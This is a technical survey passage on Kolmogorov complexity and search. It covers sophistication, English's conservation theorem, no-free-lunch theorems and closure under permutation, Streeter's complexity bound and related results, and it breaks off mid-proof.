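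Limiting the program's running time does not help with the cipher, because its program is both short and fast. Finzi and colleagues note that the time-bounded complexity of pseudo-random output is still about the length of the key. The difficulty is in finding the program, and the limit covers only the time taken to run it.

K^t is computable, because we can run every program for t steps, but there are exponentially many programs. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) reports that Liu and Pass connected the difficulty of estimating K^t to the existence of one-way functions. According to *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2026), it is a longstanding open question whether the task is NP-hard, and so at least as hard as the standard hard search problems.

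Finzi and colleagues limit the time of the observer instead. The observer's model must work out the probability of any given table within the limit, and the best model minimises

(length of the model) + (expected value of −log2 of the probability it gives the table).

They call the length of this model the source's epiplexity, which measures its structure. The other term is the source's time-bounded entropy, which measures what the observer cannot predict. They prove that, for polynomial-time observers, N bits of pseudo-random output have an entropy of nearly N and an epiplexity close to a constant. That seems right for the cipher, but the result assumes that the source draws its key at random. If the source always used the same key, a model could contain that key and predict every value. So this definition loses the appeal of Kolmogorov's, which applies to a single function.

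### Eighty thousand bits

Many practical problems contain a large amount of arbitrary data. Suppose that we must assign 100 people to 100 jobs, and that an 8-bit number gives each person's affinity for each job. The objective is the total affinity. There are 10,000 affinities, so we need about 80,000 bits to specify the function. (Slightly fewer will do, because adding a point to all of one person's affinities and subtracting a point from all of another's leaves every total unchanged.)

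At 80,000 bits, the program for the assignment objective is much longer than the one that counts ones. Dingle (2022), in *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, counts this objective as complex because its complexity grows as n² for n people. But the table has an entry for each of the 100! possible assignments, or about 9 × 10^157 entries. At 15 bits an entry, the table is more than 10^154 times as long as the program.

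For search, the comparison with the table is more informative. Each total is a sum of 100 affinities, and linear algebra shows that 9,802 suitably chosen totals determine all the others. A method that knows the form of the objective could therefore learn the whole function from fewer than 10,000 evaluations, and a standard algorithm would then find the best assignment in on the order of n³ steps. A random function on the same set could not be learned this way. The absolute number of bits matters, however, when the question is how simple the best solution must be.

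### Separating regularity from noise

K(f) counts the bits that describe structure together with the bits that describe irreducible randomness, as *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (2026) observes. In the noisy counting function, the structure takes a constant number of bits and the randomness takes 28 million. Kolmogorov suggested a way to separate the two in 1973, at a conference in Tallinn, according to Epstein's *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024).

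We describe a table x in two parts. One is a finite set S of tables that includes x, and the other is the position of x in a list of that set. This gives

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2|S| + c,

where K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints all the members of S and halts. The set expresses a regularity, and the position supplies whatever the regularity leaves open. For the noisy function, S can be the set of all tables whose entries begin with the number of ones in the input.

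Of the sets that contain x, the set of all tables has a very short description but leaves N bits for specifying x's position, while the set that contains only x takes K(x) bits to describe and leaves none. Kolmogorov's structure function records this trade-off by giving, for each number a, the smallest log2|S| among the sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ a. The function is uncomputable, although *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) notes that an algorithm can approach it from above.

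A set captures all the regularity in x if the description of the set and the index of x within it are together no longer than K(x), give or take a constant. The sophistication of x is the complexity of the simplest such set. A table of zeros has a sophistication near zero because the set that contains only that table is simple. A random table also has a sophistication near zero, because it is a typical member of the set of all tables, which is simple too. Semenov and colleagues quote an early account of the idea in which the description of a random string's structure is empty.

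In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi replaces sets with total functions, which halt on every input, and finds that the amount of meaningful information changes by at most a logarithmic term. The functions must be total because otherwise the universal machine could serve as the model for every x, with the whole program for x as the noise, and every x would have zero sophistication.

Sophistication works well for the noisy function but gives an odd result for the assignment problem, because it measures how complicated a regularity is, and a simple regularity can still be very useful. The tables generated by 100 × 100 matrices of 8-bit affinities form a set with a short description, and a function with random affinities is a typical member. Its sophistication is therefore close to zero, and its 80,000 bits of affinities count as noise even though the best assignment depends on them. The cipher's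 sophistication is also near zero, because the cipher is a typical member of the set of 2^128 tables that its keys produce.

Vitányi proves that for every length n there is a string whose sophistication is at least about n − log n − 2 log log n, so almost all its information is meaningful. Kolmogorov questioned whether such objects occur in nature. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, show that a simple random process is unlikely to produce one, because a string drawn from a simple distribution is, with high probability, typical of that distribution, which therefore serves as a simple model of the string.

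Epstein proves a related result about strings that share little information with the halting sequence, an infinite record of which programs halt. Every such string has a flat structure function, which means that complicated models bring no real gain over the simplest ones. He concludes that two-part descriptions need a restricted class of models, like the classes statisticians choose when they apply the minimum description length principle. For objective functions, the class might consist of smooth functions, or of sums in which each term involves only a few variables. Whoever chooses the class then has to decide in advance which regularities count as structure.

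### How complex is the best solution?

Dingle and Hutter ask how the complexity of a problem limits the complexity of its solutions. Suppose that we know the size n of the problem, such as the number of bits in a candidate. A program can then find the r-th best candidate as follows:

1. List all the candidates in X.
2. Compute f for each of them.
3. Sort them from best to worst, leaving ties in the order of the original list.
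4. Print the candidate in place r.

The program must contain descriptions of X, f and r, along with a fixed set of instructions. The r-th best candidate x_r therefore satisfies

K(x_r | n) ≤ K(X | n) + K(f | n) + K(r | n) + c.

The best candidate has rank r = 1, which adds only a constant. The worst has rank |X|, which the program can compute from its own list. So if the set and the function are both simple, the best and worst candidates are simple too. Most candidates in between can still be complex, because specifying their rank takes many bits.

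The bound does not account for running time, and step 2 may require evaluating more candidates than any computer could. It is also uninformative for most functions. A random table of 1-bit values for 20-bit inputs has a complexity of about a million bits, far more than that of any 20-bit string. The bound is informative only if X and f together take fewer bits to describe than a typical candidate.

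Dingle and Hutter distinguish four cases. In the most straightforward one, a simple problem has a simple optimum. For example, the string with the most ones is 11…1. RNA, whose molecules fold as their bases pair up, gives a less obvious example. If we score each folded structure by the number of sequences that fold into it, the structure with no pairs scores highest.

A simple problem can also have an optimum that looks complex, such as the first n digits of π, but the bound implies that its Kolmogorov complexity is low. Dingle thinks such optima are rare in physics, because natural objective functions are unlikely to contain a universal computer that could generate pseudo-random patterns. He allows that chaotic systems may be an exception.

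If the target is instead a random n-bit string, the problem is complex and so is its optimum, which is the string itself. Another example is the Ising model of magnetism, whose energy is a sum over pairs of two-valued variables. When each pair has a random coupling of +1 or −1, the lowest-energy state is usually complex. With pseudo-random couplings, both the function and the solution would have low complexity.

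Finally, a complex problem can have a simple optimum if the details do not affect which candidate is best. Suppose the variables in the same sum are 0 or 1, all the couplings are positive, and we want the largest total. Setting every variable to 1 is best whatever the couplings are, though listing the couplings may take many bits. Other examples are the noisy counting function and many cases of RNA folding, in which a random sequence defines an energy-minimisation problem whose solution is a simple structure.

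Dingle and Hutter distinguish complex optima from simple ones in complex problems by looking at how much of the problem's description remains once the best solution is known. If knowing the solution removes most of a long description, the solution must be complex. Their own assignment example contradicts their further claim that the solution must be simple if nearly all of the description remains. An assignment of 100 people takes at most about 525 bits to specify, which is under 1% of the 80,000 bits in the problem. This share shrinks towards zero as the number of people, n, grows, because the solution takes about n log2 n bits and the problem takes on the order of n². Yet the best assignment for random affinities is typically about as complex as an assignment can be.

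A function's simplicity does not determine how hard its optimum is to find. Counting ones and a needle at 11…1 are both simple functions with the same simple optimum, but a method with no information about the needle's location must try about half of all candidates on average. Everitt and colleagues cite several papers that found that Kolmogorov complexity is imperfectly related to how easily a function can be searched. One of these, *Information Perspective of Optimization* (Borenstein and Poli, 2006), considers the set of all decisions an algorithm might make during a run, and argues that the expected complexity of this set is a better measure of difficulty than the complexity of the function.

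## Searching and predicting a function with no structure

In the 2000 paper that worked out the 32-bit case above, English argues that almost every function is easy to optimise and hard to predict. This is because when a short program evaluates a random function point by point, the values it reads form a random sequence. The sequence contains many good values, but the values already read don't help to predict the next one.

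### Tables and traces

English treats search and prediction as two uses of the same procedure. A program picks a point, reads the function's value there, uses the values read so far to pick the next point, and continues until it has read every point exactly once. Any random numbers it uses come from a generator with a fixed seed, so the same function always leads to the same run. The trace is the list of values in the order the program read them. An optimiser's score depends on how good the values in the trace are and how early they appear. A learner must also guess each value just before reading it, and its score is the share of correct guesses.

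For example, suppose a program for functions on 3-bit inputs reads 000 first. It then reads the other points in ascending order if the value there is 1, and in descending order if it is 0. The table 01101001 starts with 0, so its trace is 01001011, which is that 0 followed by the other seven bits in reverse.

Anyone with the program and the trace can recover the table. The trace starts with 0, so the program must have gone to 111 next, and the second value belongs there. The third belongs to 110, and so on. This works for every program of this kind, because the choice of each point depends only on values earlier in the trace. Two different tables therefore never produce the same trace, and every string of N bits is the trace of exactly one table.

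### The conservation theorem

English proves that a table and its trace have nearly the same complexity. Let p be the search program. Given p and the trace, another program can find the table by generate-and-test:

1. Go through all tables of N bits in order.
2. Run p on each of them.
3. When the result matches the given trace, print that table and halt.

Only one table can match. The procedure needs p, the shortest program for the trace, and some fixed instructions, so K(table) ≤ K(trace) + K(p) + c. In the other direction, running p on the table produces the trace, so K(trace) ≤ K(table) + K(p) + c. Together these give

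|K(table) − K(trace)| ≤ K(p) + c.

Generate-and-test would take an absurdly long time, but K ignores running time. (Replaying the run, as in the 3-bit example, proves the same bound with a fast procedure.)

A random function with 32-bit inputs and 32-bit values has a table of 2^37 bits, so the trace of a 10,000-bit search program on it compresses by less than one part in ten million.

Real searches stop long before they have read the whole table, so English extends the result to the first part of a trace. If we could compress the first million values by much more than the length of p, we could store them compressed, copy out the rest of the trace, add p, and recover the table from a description shorter than the table itself. This is impossible for a random function, so the first part of the trace compresses by at most about K(p) bits, plus a few dozen to record where it ends. The limit means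 little if the search stops after 100 evaluations, because the program is then longer than the data. After 2^20 evaluations of 32-bit values, however, the program's 10,000 bits are only 0.03% of the data.

### Good values are everywhere

In a random trace of 32-bit values, the first bit of each value must be 1 about half the time. Otherwise, we could compress the trace by using less space to encode the more common bit. About half of the values are therefore in the upper half of the range. By the same reasoning about the second bit, about a quarter are in the top quarter, and so on.

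Vitányi, in *Randomness*, gives a precise version for strings of bits. If a string of n bits compresses by at most δ bits, the number of ones in it differs from n/2 by less than

√((δ + c) n ln 2).

For a table of 2^20 one-bit values, the share of ones stays between 47.4% and 52.6% even if δ + c is as large as 1,000 bits. Vitányi proves a similar bound for the frequencies of short blocks of bits. A string of maximal complexity never has exactly as many zeros as ones, because that equality is a regularity. Only about one table in 1,300 of this size has this property, so such a table can be described in about ten fewer bits.

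These figures describe the whole table, and good values might still be concentrated in some region that a clever search could find. A bound that Ratsaby (2009), in *Random scattering of bits by prediction*, reviews rules this out for short programs. It concerns selection rules, which repeatedly pick an unread bit of a string, decide whether to select it, and only then read it. If a rule R selects l bits from a string x of n bits, the share of ones among them differs from one half by at most

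c √((n − K(x) + K(R) + 2 log K(R)) / l),

where both complexities are conditional on n. For a random string, n − K(x) is close to zero or negative, so only a long rule can select a large sample with many more ones than zeros. For a rule of fixed length, selecting 100 times as many bits makes the bound ten times smaller.

A search of a random function therefore works about as well as random sampling, and random sampling works well. English takes a function with 2^32 points and supposes that all but a fraction 0.99999 of them are good, which is one point in 100,000. (His text describes this as a one-in-ten-thousand value, which does not match the figure.) The probability that a million evaluations miss every good point is about

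0.99999^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−10) ≈ 4.5 × 10^(−5).

If one point in 10,000 were good, the probability would be e^(−100), or about 4 × 10^(−44). The size of the domain hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of evaluations. A search needs about 4,600 evaluations to have a 99% chance of finding a value in the top thousandth, whether the domain has a billion points or 2^300. English concludes that for the vast majority of functions no strategy is better than visiting many points as fast as possible.

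### Guesses succeed at the chance rate

The bound on selection rules also limits prediction. The points where a learner guesses 1 are a selection from the table, so in a random table about half of those guesses are correct. The same is true of its guesses of 0. With k equally common values instead of two, about one guess in k is correct.

To do better, a learner must be long. Suppose that it guesses 60% of a table of 2^20 one-bit values correctly. Instead of the trace, we can store the learner and a list of which guesses were wrong. The list has a one in 40% of its places, so it compresses to about 97.1% of its length, a saving of some 30,000 bits. If the learner were much shorter than that, we would have compressed a random table. The same calculation for other success rates gives the following minimum lengths, apart from a constant and a few dozen bits:

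| Correct guesses | Minimum length of the learner |
|---|---|
| 55% | 7,600 bits |
| 60% | 30,000 bits |
| 75% | 198,000 bits |
| 90% | 557,000 bits |
| 100% | 1,048,576 bits |

The earlier bound applied to programs that get 60% of values right without access to the table. A learner sees each true value after guessing it and can choose which point to try next, but neither advantage helps when the table is random.

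English also counts possible sequences of guesses. With 2^32 points and 65 categories, a learner that guesses correctly at only 1.001 times the chance rate is eight standard deviations above the average. Fewer than one sequence of guesses in 10^15 does that well.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, prove a similar limit for classifiers that assign probabilities to labels. The cost of a label is −log2 of the probability that the classifier gives it, so a confident correct prediction costs little. If someone draws n labels uniformly at random from C classes, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier p has an average cost of at least

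log2 C − (K(p) + 2 log2 K(p) + log2(1/δ) + c) / n

bits per label. For a million labels from two classes, a 10,000-bit classifier cannot get the cost much below 0.99 bits, and tossing a coin costs 1 bit. The theorem covers every classifier at once, including those fitted to these very labels. A classifier with more than a million bits escapes the limit because it has room to store all the labels.

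### How good is good enough?

Optimisation looks easy in these results because any value near the top counts as a success. Finding the very best value can take far longer. Suppose that m of the points in X have the maximum value. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the expected number of evaluations needed to find one of them, averaged over all functions with m maxima:

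(|X| + 1) / (m + 1).

If the points are listed in the order the search visits them, the m maxima divide the other |X| − m points into m + 1 groups: those before the first maximum, those between the first and the second, and so on. The groups have the same average size, so the search evaluates an average of (|X| − m)/(m + 1) points before the first maximum. Adding one evaluation for the maximum itself gives the formula.

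The number of maxima in a random function depends on how finely it distinguishes values. For 2^20 points:

| Bits per value | Typical number of maxima | Expected evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | 2 |
| 8 | 4,096 | 256 |
| 16 | 16 | 62,000 |
| 32 | 1 | 524,000 |

All four rows describe random functions. With 32-bit values, a search finds a value in the top thousandth after about 1,000 evaluations, but it must evaluate half of all points on average to find the maximum. So the claim that "almost all functions are easy to optimise" holds for finding a value in a given top fraction, but not for finding a unique best point.

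*Continuous-Time Quantum Algorithms for Unstructured Problems* (2013) examines the function that counts the ones in an n-bit string, with its values shuffled among the inputs. Each value k from 0 to n still occurs as often as there are strings with k ones, but the values have no useful arrangement. With 20-bit inputs, flipping one bit at a time finds the maximum of the original function in 21 evaluations. After 1,000 evaluations of the shuffled version, the best value found is typically 17, and finding the single input with value 20 takes about 524,000 evaluations on average. The paper's quantum algorithm is faster, but its running time grows like √N/n for N = 2^n points, which is still exponential in n.

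Even when the values have some structure, a problem can be hard because the solution must be very good. In *The algorithmic hardness threshold for continuous random energy models* (2018), Addario-Berry and Maillard study random functions on N-bit strings with hierarchically correlated values. They calculate a threshold x* and prove that, for any ε > 0, finding a value of at least (x* + ε)N takes exponentially many evaluations.

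### Needles

The hardest functions to optimise are among the simplest. A needle function has one value at a single input and a lower value everywhere else. On 20-bit inputs, it can be computed by a program of at most 20 bits plus a constant, but any search without information about the needle's position needs an average of (2^20 + 1)/2 evaluations, or about 524,000, to find it. For a random function with the same inputs and the same two values, the average to find the higher value is 2.

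Every evaluation that misses the needle returns 0, which rules out only that point. At the start of the search, an evaluation yields about 0.00002 bits of information on average, while the needle's position takes 20 bits to specify. Functions that count how many bits of the input agree with an unknown n-bit target also take about n bits to specify, but each evaluation can return any of n + 1 values. According to *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics*, between about n/log2 n and 2n/log2 n evaluations are enough to find the target when n is large.

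No set of functions is harder than the needles by this measure. According to the same survey, sampling points at random without repetition finds an optimum of any function after at most (|X| + 1)/2 evaluations on average. The needles require exactly this many. The difficulty is a property of the set of possible functions, because if we already know which needle function we have, one evaluation at the right point is enough.

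A needle function is harder to search than a random function but easier to predict. A learner that always guesses 0 is wrong only once in 2^20 guesses on a needle function and half the time on a random one. Almost all values of a needle function are equal, which makes a typical value easy to predict but doesn't help locate the exception.

English describes needle functions as the non-constant functions of lowest complexity and the hardest to optimise. But the function that counts ones is just as simple and is easy to optimise. Also, the very simplest needle functions have their needle at a simple point such as 11…1, which a search could try early. *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization* proposes sampling candidates with probabilities that fall with their complexity, which finds a unique optimum x* after about 2^K(x*|n) draws on average, ignoring a constant factor. This is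 quick if x* is simple, although nobody can carry out the sampling exactly, because K is uncomputable. For most needles, K(x*|n) is close to n, so the method saves little.

### What holds without a distribution

English calls his results distribution-free because they concern individual functions and do not depend on how likely each function is. That description fits the conservation theorem, which holds for every table and every search program. The theorem implies the limits on learners for each random table separately, without averaging.

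The figure of 4.5 × 10^(−5) has a different basis. English fixes a function, counts the permutations of its values that put no good value among the first million, and assumes that equally many programs produce each permutation. The figure is therefore the proportion of search orders that fail on that function. The same formula gives the proportion of shuffled versions of the function on which one fixed program fails. In both cases it is an average, which does not determine how a particular short program performs on a particular random function.

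The conservation theorem answers that question, but with a much weaker guarantee. If good values are the top 1/100,000 of the possible range, the probability of missing every good point in a million evaluations is e^(−10), so a trace that does so compresses by only about 14 bits. This is far less than the length of a search program, so the failure does not contradict the randomness of the function. About one search order in 22,000 fails on any given function of this kind, and 15 extra bits are enough to pick one out of 22,000. To guarantee that every 10,000-bit program finds a good point, the search must be long enough that missing them all would save more than 10,000 bits. This takes about 700 million evaluations, or a sixth of the 2^32 points.

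Long programs can do far better or far worse. A program that contains the whole table can guess every value correctly, or visit the points from worst to best. In his 2000 paper, English says that programs that excel encode prior knowledge. In a preface added later to English (1996), *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers*, he rejects the similar idea that an optimiser has prior information about functions. He argues that a program is biased towards certain points, and that this bias may suit a function even if nobody has learned anything about that function.

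The word "typical" in the title of English's 2000 paper also relies on the counting proof, which gives every function the same weight and shows that almost all are random. The conclusions about search and prediction do not require equal weights. English points out that they hold under any distribution that gives all its probability to highly random functions, except for programs that happen to match a likely function. They do not extend to compressible functions, for which the conservation theorem implies that a short program obtains a compressible trace. That trace may reach the best value within 21 evaluations, as it can when the function counts ones, or it may consist of half a million zeros before the needle.

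## No-free-lunch theorems and the sets of functions they cover

All search methods perform equally well when their performance is averaged over all functions from X to Y. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved this in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* for any way of scoring a search by the values it finds. The theorem depends on a symmetry of the set of functions rather than on incompressibility, even though almost all the functions in the average are random. The set of all random functions lacks this symmetry, while some sets of very simple functions have it.

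### The theorem on three points

A search method's score after m steps can be any function of the m values it has read, such as the best of them. Under the theorem, any two methods score k on equally many of the functions from X to Y, for every m, every scoring rule and every number k. So they have the same average score and the same spread of scores.

Each function in this example assigns 0 or 1 to each of three points, p, q and r. Method A always reads p, q and r in that order. Method B reads r first, followed by p and then q if the value at r is 1, or q and then p if it is 0.

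| Values at p, q, r | Trace of A | Trace of B |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 | 100 |
| 010 | 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 | 101 |
| 100 | 100 | 001 |
| 101 | 101 | 110 |
| 110 | 110 | 011 |
| 111 | 111 | 111 |

Each of the eight possible traces appears exactly once in each column. If the score is the best value after two evaluations, A scores 0 on 000 and 001, B scores 0 on 000 and 100, and both score 1 on the other six functions. Any other score also depends only on the trace, so the two methods tie on it as well.

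The proof for larger sets is the same. The previous section showed that every string of the right length is the trace of exactly one table, so all methods produce the same collection of traces. A randomised method is a random choice among deterministic ones, which all have the same average, so it has that average too.

Wolpert and Macready point out that hill descending, which always moves to a worse neighbour, therefore finds a maximum as quickly on average as hill climbing does. If a method beats random search on some functions, its losses on the others cancel the gain.

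The theorem counts only evaluations of new points and ignores computing time. Jansen (2012), in *CS4618 Artificial Intelligence I*, gives an example where few evaluations are needed but the computing time can be large. Suppose that the objective is a constant plus a weight for each bit that is 1 and a weight for each pair of bits that are both 1. With 100 bits, a method can learn all the weights by evaluating 00…0, the 100 strings with a single one and the 4,950 strings with two. It can then compute the best string from the weights and evaluate it. The theorem counts only these 5,052 evaluations, even though computing the best string is an NP-hard problem.

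Jansen also objects that nobody optimises all functions. Java programs of up to a gigabyte can implement fewer than one in 10^(2 × 10^12) of the functions with 40-bit inputs and 8-bit values. The 1997 theorem therefore averages almost entirely over functions that nobody could implement, and it would matter more if it also held for smaller sets of functions.

### Closure under permutation

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley found in 2001 exactly which sets of functions the no-free-lunch theorem holds for. A set of functions is closed under permutation if shuffling the values of any member among the points of X always gives a function in the set. As Whitley and Watson state in *Complexity Theory and the No Free Lunch Theorem*, when all functions in a set have equal weight, all search methods perform equally on every measure if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

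Shuffling preserves how often each value occurs. On three points, the eight functions therefore fall into four classes, according to the number of ones:

- 000
- 001, 010 and 100
- 011, 101 and 110
- 111

A closed set contains either all or none of each class. For example, the middle two classes together form a closed set, but {001, 100} is not closed because it lacks 010.

To see why closure is sufficient, we can run method A on a function f in the set and list the values it reads. We then run method B, assigning each point it picks the next value on the list. This builds a shuffled version of f, which belongs to the set because the set is closed, and B's trace on it is the same as A's trace on f. A's traces differ between functions, so the new functions differ too, and the procedure matches the members of the set one-to-one. A and B therefore have the same collection of traces.

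For the converse, suppose that the set contains f but not some shuffled version g. Let A read the points in a fixed order, and let v be its trace on f. Let B read them in the fixed order that gives v on g, so no other function gives B that trace. If the trace v earns 1 point and any other trace earns 0, A scores on one function in the set, f, while B scores on none.

Nobody would use that score in practice, so a set that is not closed may still offer no useful advantage. Particular methods can also tie on a given score over a set that is not closed. Igel's *No Free Lunch Theorems* describes work by Whitley and Rowe on such sets, which they call focus sets. In the table above, A and B tie on the set of 001 and 100 if the score is the best value after two evaluations, because each method fails on one function.

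For every function on which hill climbing does well, the pairing gives another on which hill descending does equally well. Whitley and Watson suspect that these other functions may be compressible, and see no good formal reason for calling one method reasonable and the other unreasonable. They are right about compressibility, because the pairing is a mechanical procedure. The new function has a program made up of the old function's program, the two search methods and some fixed instructions, so if the old function is simple and the methods are short, the new function is simple too. A function can therefore have a short program and still not suit hill climbing.

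### Unequal probabilities

Igel and Toussaint (2004), in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*, extend the result to functions with unequal probabilities. All methods tie on every score if and only if any two functions that are shuffled versions of each other have the same probability. Functions that are not shuffled versions of each other may have different probabilities. For functions on three points, the condition holds if 001, 010 and 100 have probability 20% each and 111 has the other 40%.

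Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions for Which a No Free Lunch Result …*, independently derived the same condition and also stated it in terms of learning. Whatever a method has observed so far, any given value must be equally likely at every unvisited point. Observations can still give information about which values remain, but not about which unvisited points are more likely to have them. In the 20–40 example, if a method reads a 1 and then a 0, the third value must be 0.

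Streeter shows how strong this assumption is with an example. Inputs have 32 bits, values lie between 0 and 1, and a method samples 1,000 points from each of two regions. The values average 0.7 in the first region and 0.3 in the second. Under the assumption, this difference is an extreme coincidence and gives no reason to expect a higher value from either region at the next point, although most people would bet on the first. The assumption also implies that flipping one bit of an input has the same expected effect on its value as flipping every bit, so the property that Wallace and Aleti use to explain local search cannot hold on average.

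### Simple functions can form a closed set

The needle functions on n-bit inputs form a set closed under permutation, because shuffling the values only moves the needle. All search methods therefore perform equally well on average over this set. Yet its functions are among the most compressible, since each has a program of at most n bits plus a constant.

Whitley and Watson conjecture that a closed set of compressible functions must have little information in its values, and counting shows why. For 20-bit inputs and 1-bit values, all functions with a given number of ones form a class. By Kraft's inequality, at least half the functions in a class of M need log2 M bits or more to describe.

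| Points with value 1, out of 2^20 | Bits that at least half the class needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 178 |
| 1,000 | about 11,500 |
| 524,288 | about 1,048,566 |

The functions in a class can all be highly compressible only if the class is small, which requires nearly all the values to be equal. If a function's values vary a lot, most of its shuffled versions are close to random, however simple the original is.

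Incompressibility does not guarantee closure either. If the values of a random function on the same inputs are shuffled so that all the zeros come first, a program can print the result from the number of ones alone, so it needs at most 21 bits plus a constant. The set of all random functions is therefore not closed, and the exact theorem fails for it. The differences between methods are still tiny, because almost all shuffled versions of a random function are also random.

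### Streeter's bound

Streeter showed that the set of all functions with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most k bits is not closed under permutation unless k is very large.

The proof compares two counts. There are at most 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of k bits or fewer, so the set has at most that many members. Now choose a simple function h that belongs to the set and has a large number G of distinct shuffled versions, counting h itself. If G is greater than 2^(k+1) − 1, the set has no room for all of them, so it is not closed. The methods therefore cannot tie on every score as long as

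K(h) ≤ k < log2(G + 1) − 1.

For h, Streeter uses the remainder when x is divided by |Y|. Its program takes some tens of bytes, and it takes every value about equally often, which makes G as large as possible. He calculates the upper limit on k for three cases:

| Length of input | Length of value | Upper limit on k, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1 bit | 6.55 × 10^4 |
| 32 bytes | 1 byte | 9.26 × 10^77 |
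| 500 bytes | 4 bytes | 4.22 × 10^1205 |

In the second case, the methods can tie on every score only if the set admits functions that need about 9.26 × 10^77 bits (or if k is too small to admit h). Streeter compares this with an estimate of 10^80 atoms in the universe. To three significant figures, the limit equals the length of the function's table, which is 8 × 2^256 bits. The two differ by only about 32,000 bits, according to Stirling's approximation for factorials. So the theorem fails for sets limited by program length until the limit is almost long enough to admit every function.

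For the third case, Streeter considers a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, whose objective function is compiled code of perhaps tens of megabytes. The code is less than 10^10 bits long, and the limit is more than 10^1205 bits.

The same comparison works for any set with fewer functions than one of its members has shuffled versions. The objectives for assigning 100 people to 100 jobs, described earlier, take about 80,000 bits to specify, so there are at most about 2^80,000 of them. A typical one has more than 2^(10^158) shuffled versions, so almost none of those versions are assignment objectives. Whitley and Watson argue similarly that NP-complete problems, whose descriptions have polynomial length, cannot generate every shuffled version of a function whose values are all different.

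Streeter acknowledges that his proof does not identify a good search method. It implies that some methods differ on some score, but not that any beats random search or that anybody would use that score. The difference can also be tiny. For example, the set of functions with a complexity of at most 65,500 bits is not closed under permutation, but almost all its members are within a few dozen bits of the maximum complexity, so short search methods perform almost identically on it. Streeter also proves the same kind of result for a distribution that favours functions with short programs.

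### How many sets are closed?

Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets. Since a closed set is a union of classes, we only need the number of classes, which is the number of ways to divide |X| points among |Y| values:

C(|X| + |Y| − 1, |X|),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each class is either in the set or not, so if there are c classes, there are 2^c − 1 non-empty closed sets. On three points with two values, c = 4, which gives 15 closed sets out of 255, or about 6%.

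With 3-bit inputs and 1-bit values, there are eight points and nine classes, one for each possible number of ones. The share of non-empty sets that are closed is

(2^9 − 1) / (2^256 − 1) ≈ 4.4 × 10^(−75).

Igel and Toussaint's 2001 preprint puts this share far below 10^(−170), which does not agree with their formula. The correct share is still negligible and falls rapidly as X and Y grow. Igel and Toussaint also prove that a randomly chosen distribution meets the condition with probability zero.

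Igel and Toussaint conclude that someone interested in only some of the possible functions can be almost certain that the theorem does not apply, provided that the set of interesting functions is chosen uniformly at random. This assumption gives equal weight to every set of functions, so it has the same weakness as the original theorem, which gives equal weight to every function. Whitley and Watson object that any particular collection of problems is also vanishingly improbable under this assumption, including the ones people want to solve. Igel and Toussaint themselves ask whether the closed sets might be the ones that matter in practice, since their absolute number grows rapidly.

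A uniformly random set is also a poor model of a practical problem class. Choosing one means tossing a coin for each function to decide whether to include it, so the set contains about half of all functions. With 20-bit inputs and 1-bit values, almost all its members would be random. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a given method's average over the set would typically differ from its average over all functions by less than 2^(−524,288). The set is almost certainly not closed, but the resulting advantage would be too small to detect.

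### Limits on steepness and local optima

Igel and Toussaint's second argument uses neighbourhoods and does not depend on choosing a set at random. In practice, the points of X usually have a neighbourhood structure, and people who use search methods expect the objective to respect it in some way. Shuffling does not preserve this structure, because a shuffle can move any two points into neighbouring positions as long as some pairs of points are neighbours and others are not.

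A set of functions is not closed under shuffling if every member's maximum steepness is smaller than the largest range of values that any member has. Shuffling the member with that range can make its best and worst points neighbours, and the resulting function is too steep to belong to the set. For example, the function that counts the ones in a 20-bit string changes by one with each flipped bit, but a shuffled version can have 0 next to 20.

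The limit needs to apply to only one part of the input. If a design consists of a temperature and an arbitrary catalogue number, it is enough that changing the temperature by one step cannot move the cost from its lowest value to its highest. The cost may depend on the catalogue number in any way.

A set of functions defined by a limit on the number of local minima is also not closed under shuffling if shuffling some member's values can push it over the limit. Shuffling can usually create more local minima.

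This is a better reason to set the theorem aside than the count of closed sets, because it relies on a property that people can check or at least defend for their own problem. Whether it gives a search method a real advantage depends on how strict the limit is. Igel and Toussaint's example is the set of all functions from n-bit strings to 0 and 1 that have fewer than 2^(n−1) local minima. Only two functions reach that number, parity and its opposite. Without them the set is not closed, but it still contains every other function, so search methods still perform almost equally on average. Both excluded functions have very short programs, so the exact theorem's failure here is unrelated to compressibility.

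Stricter limits do help, as in Jiang and Chen's result on bounded steepness. Streeter points to an algorithm by Christensen and Oppacher that outperforms random search when nearby points tend to have similar values. Igel and Toussaint write that when the theorem does not hold, there is in general the possibility of a "Free Appetizer", but not a free lunch. The phrase comes from *Perhaps Not a Free Lunch But At Least a Free Appetizer* (1999), in which Droste, Jansen and Wegener argue that the setting of the 1997 theorem does not model real optimisation.

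### Almost no free lunch

Droste, Jansen and Wegener nevertheless found a limit on search that does not require a closed set. *Optimization with Randomized Search Heuristics* (2001) shows that for each function a method optimises efficiently, one can construct many related functions on which the same method does badly.

Let f be any function from n-bit strings to the values 0, 1, …, N − 1, and take any search method, randomised or not. There are at least

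N^(2^(n/3) − 1)

functions f* that differ from f on at most 2^(n/3) inputs and whose optimum the method finds within 2^(n/3) evaluations with a probability of at most 2^(−n/3). Exponentially many of these functions exceed f by only O(n), meaning at most a constant times n, in Kolmogorov complexity, circuit size and evaluation time.

The functions f* may also take the value N, which f cannot. Igel's review omits this condition, but the theorem is false without it. If f has the highest permitted value everywhere, any function that differs from it at only 2^(n/3) points still has that value almost everywhere, so random sampling finds an optimum almost at once.

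Jansen sketches the proof. As an example, let n = 60 and let f count the ones in its input, so that N = 61.

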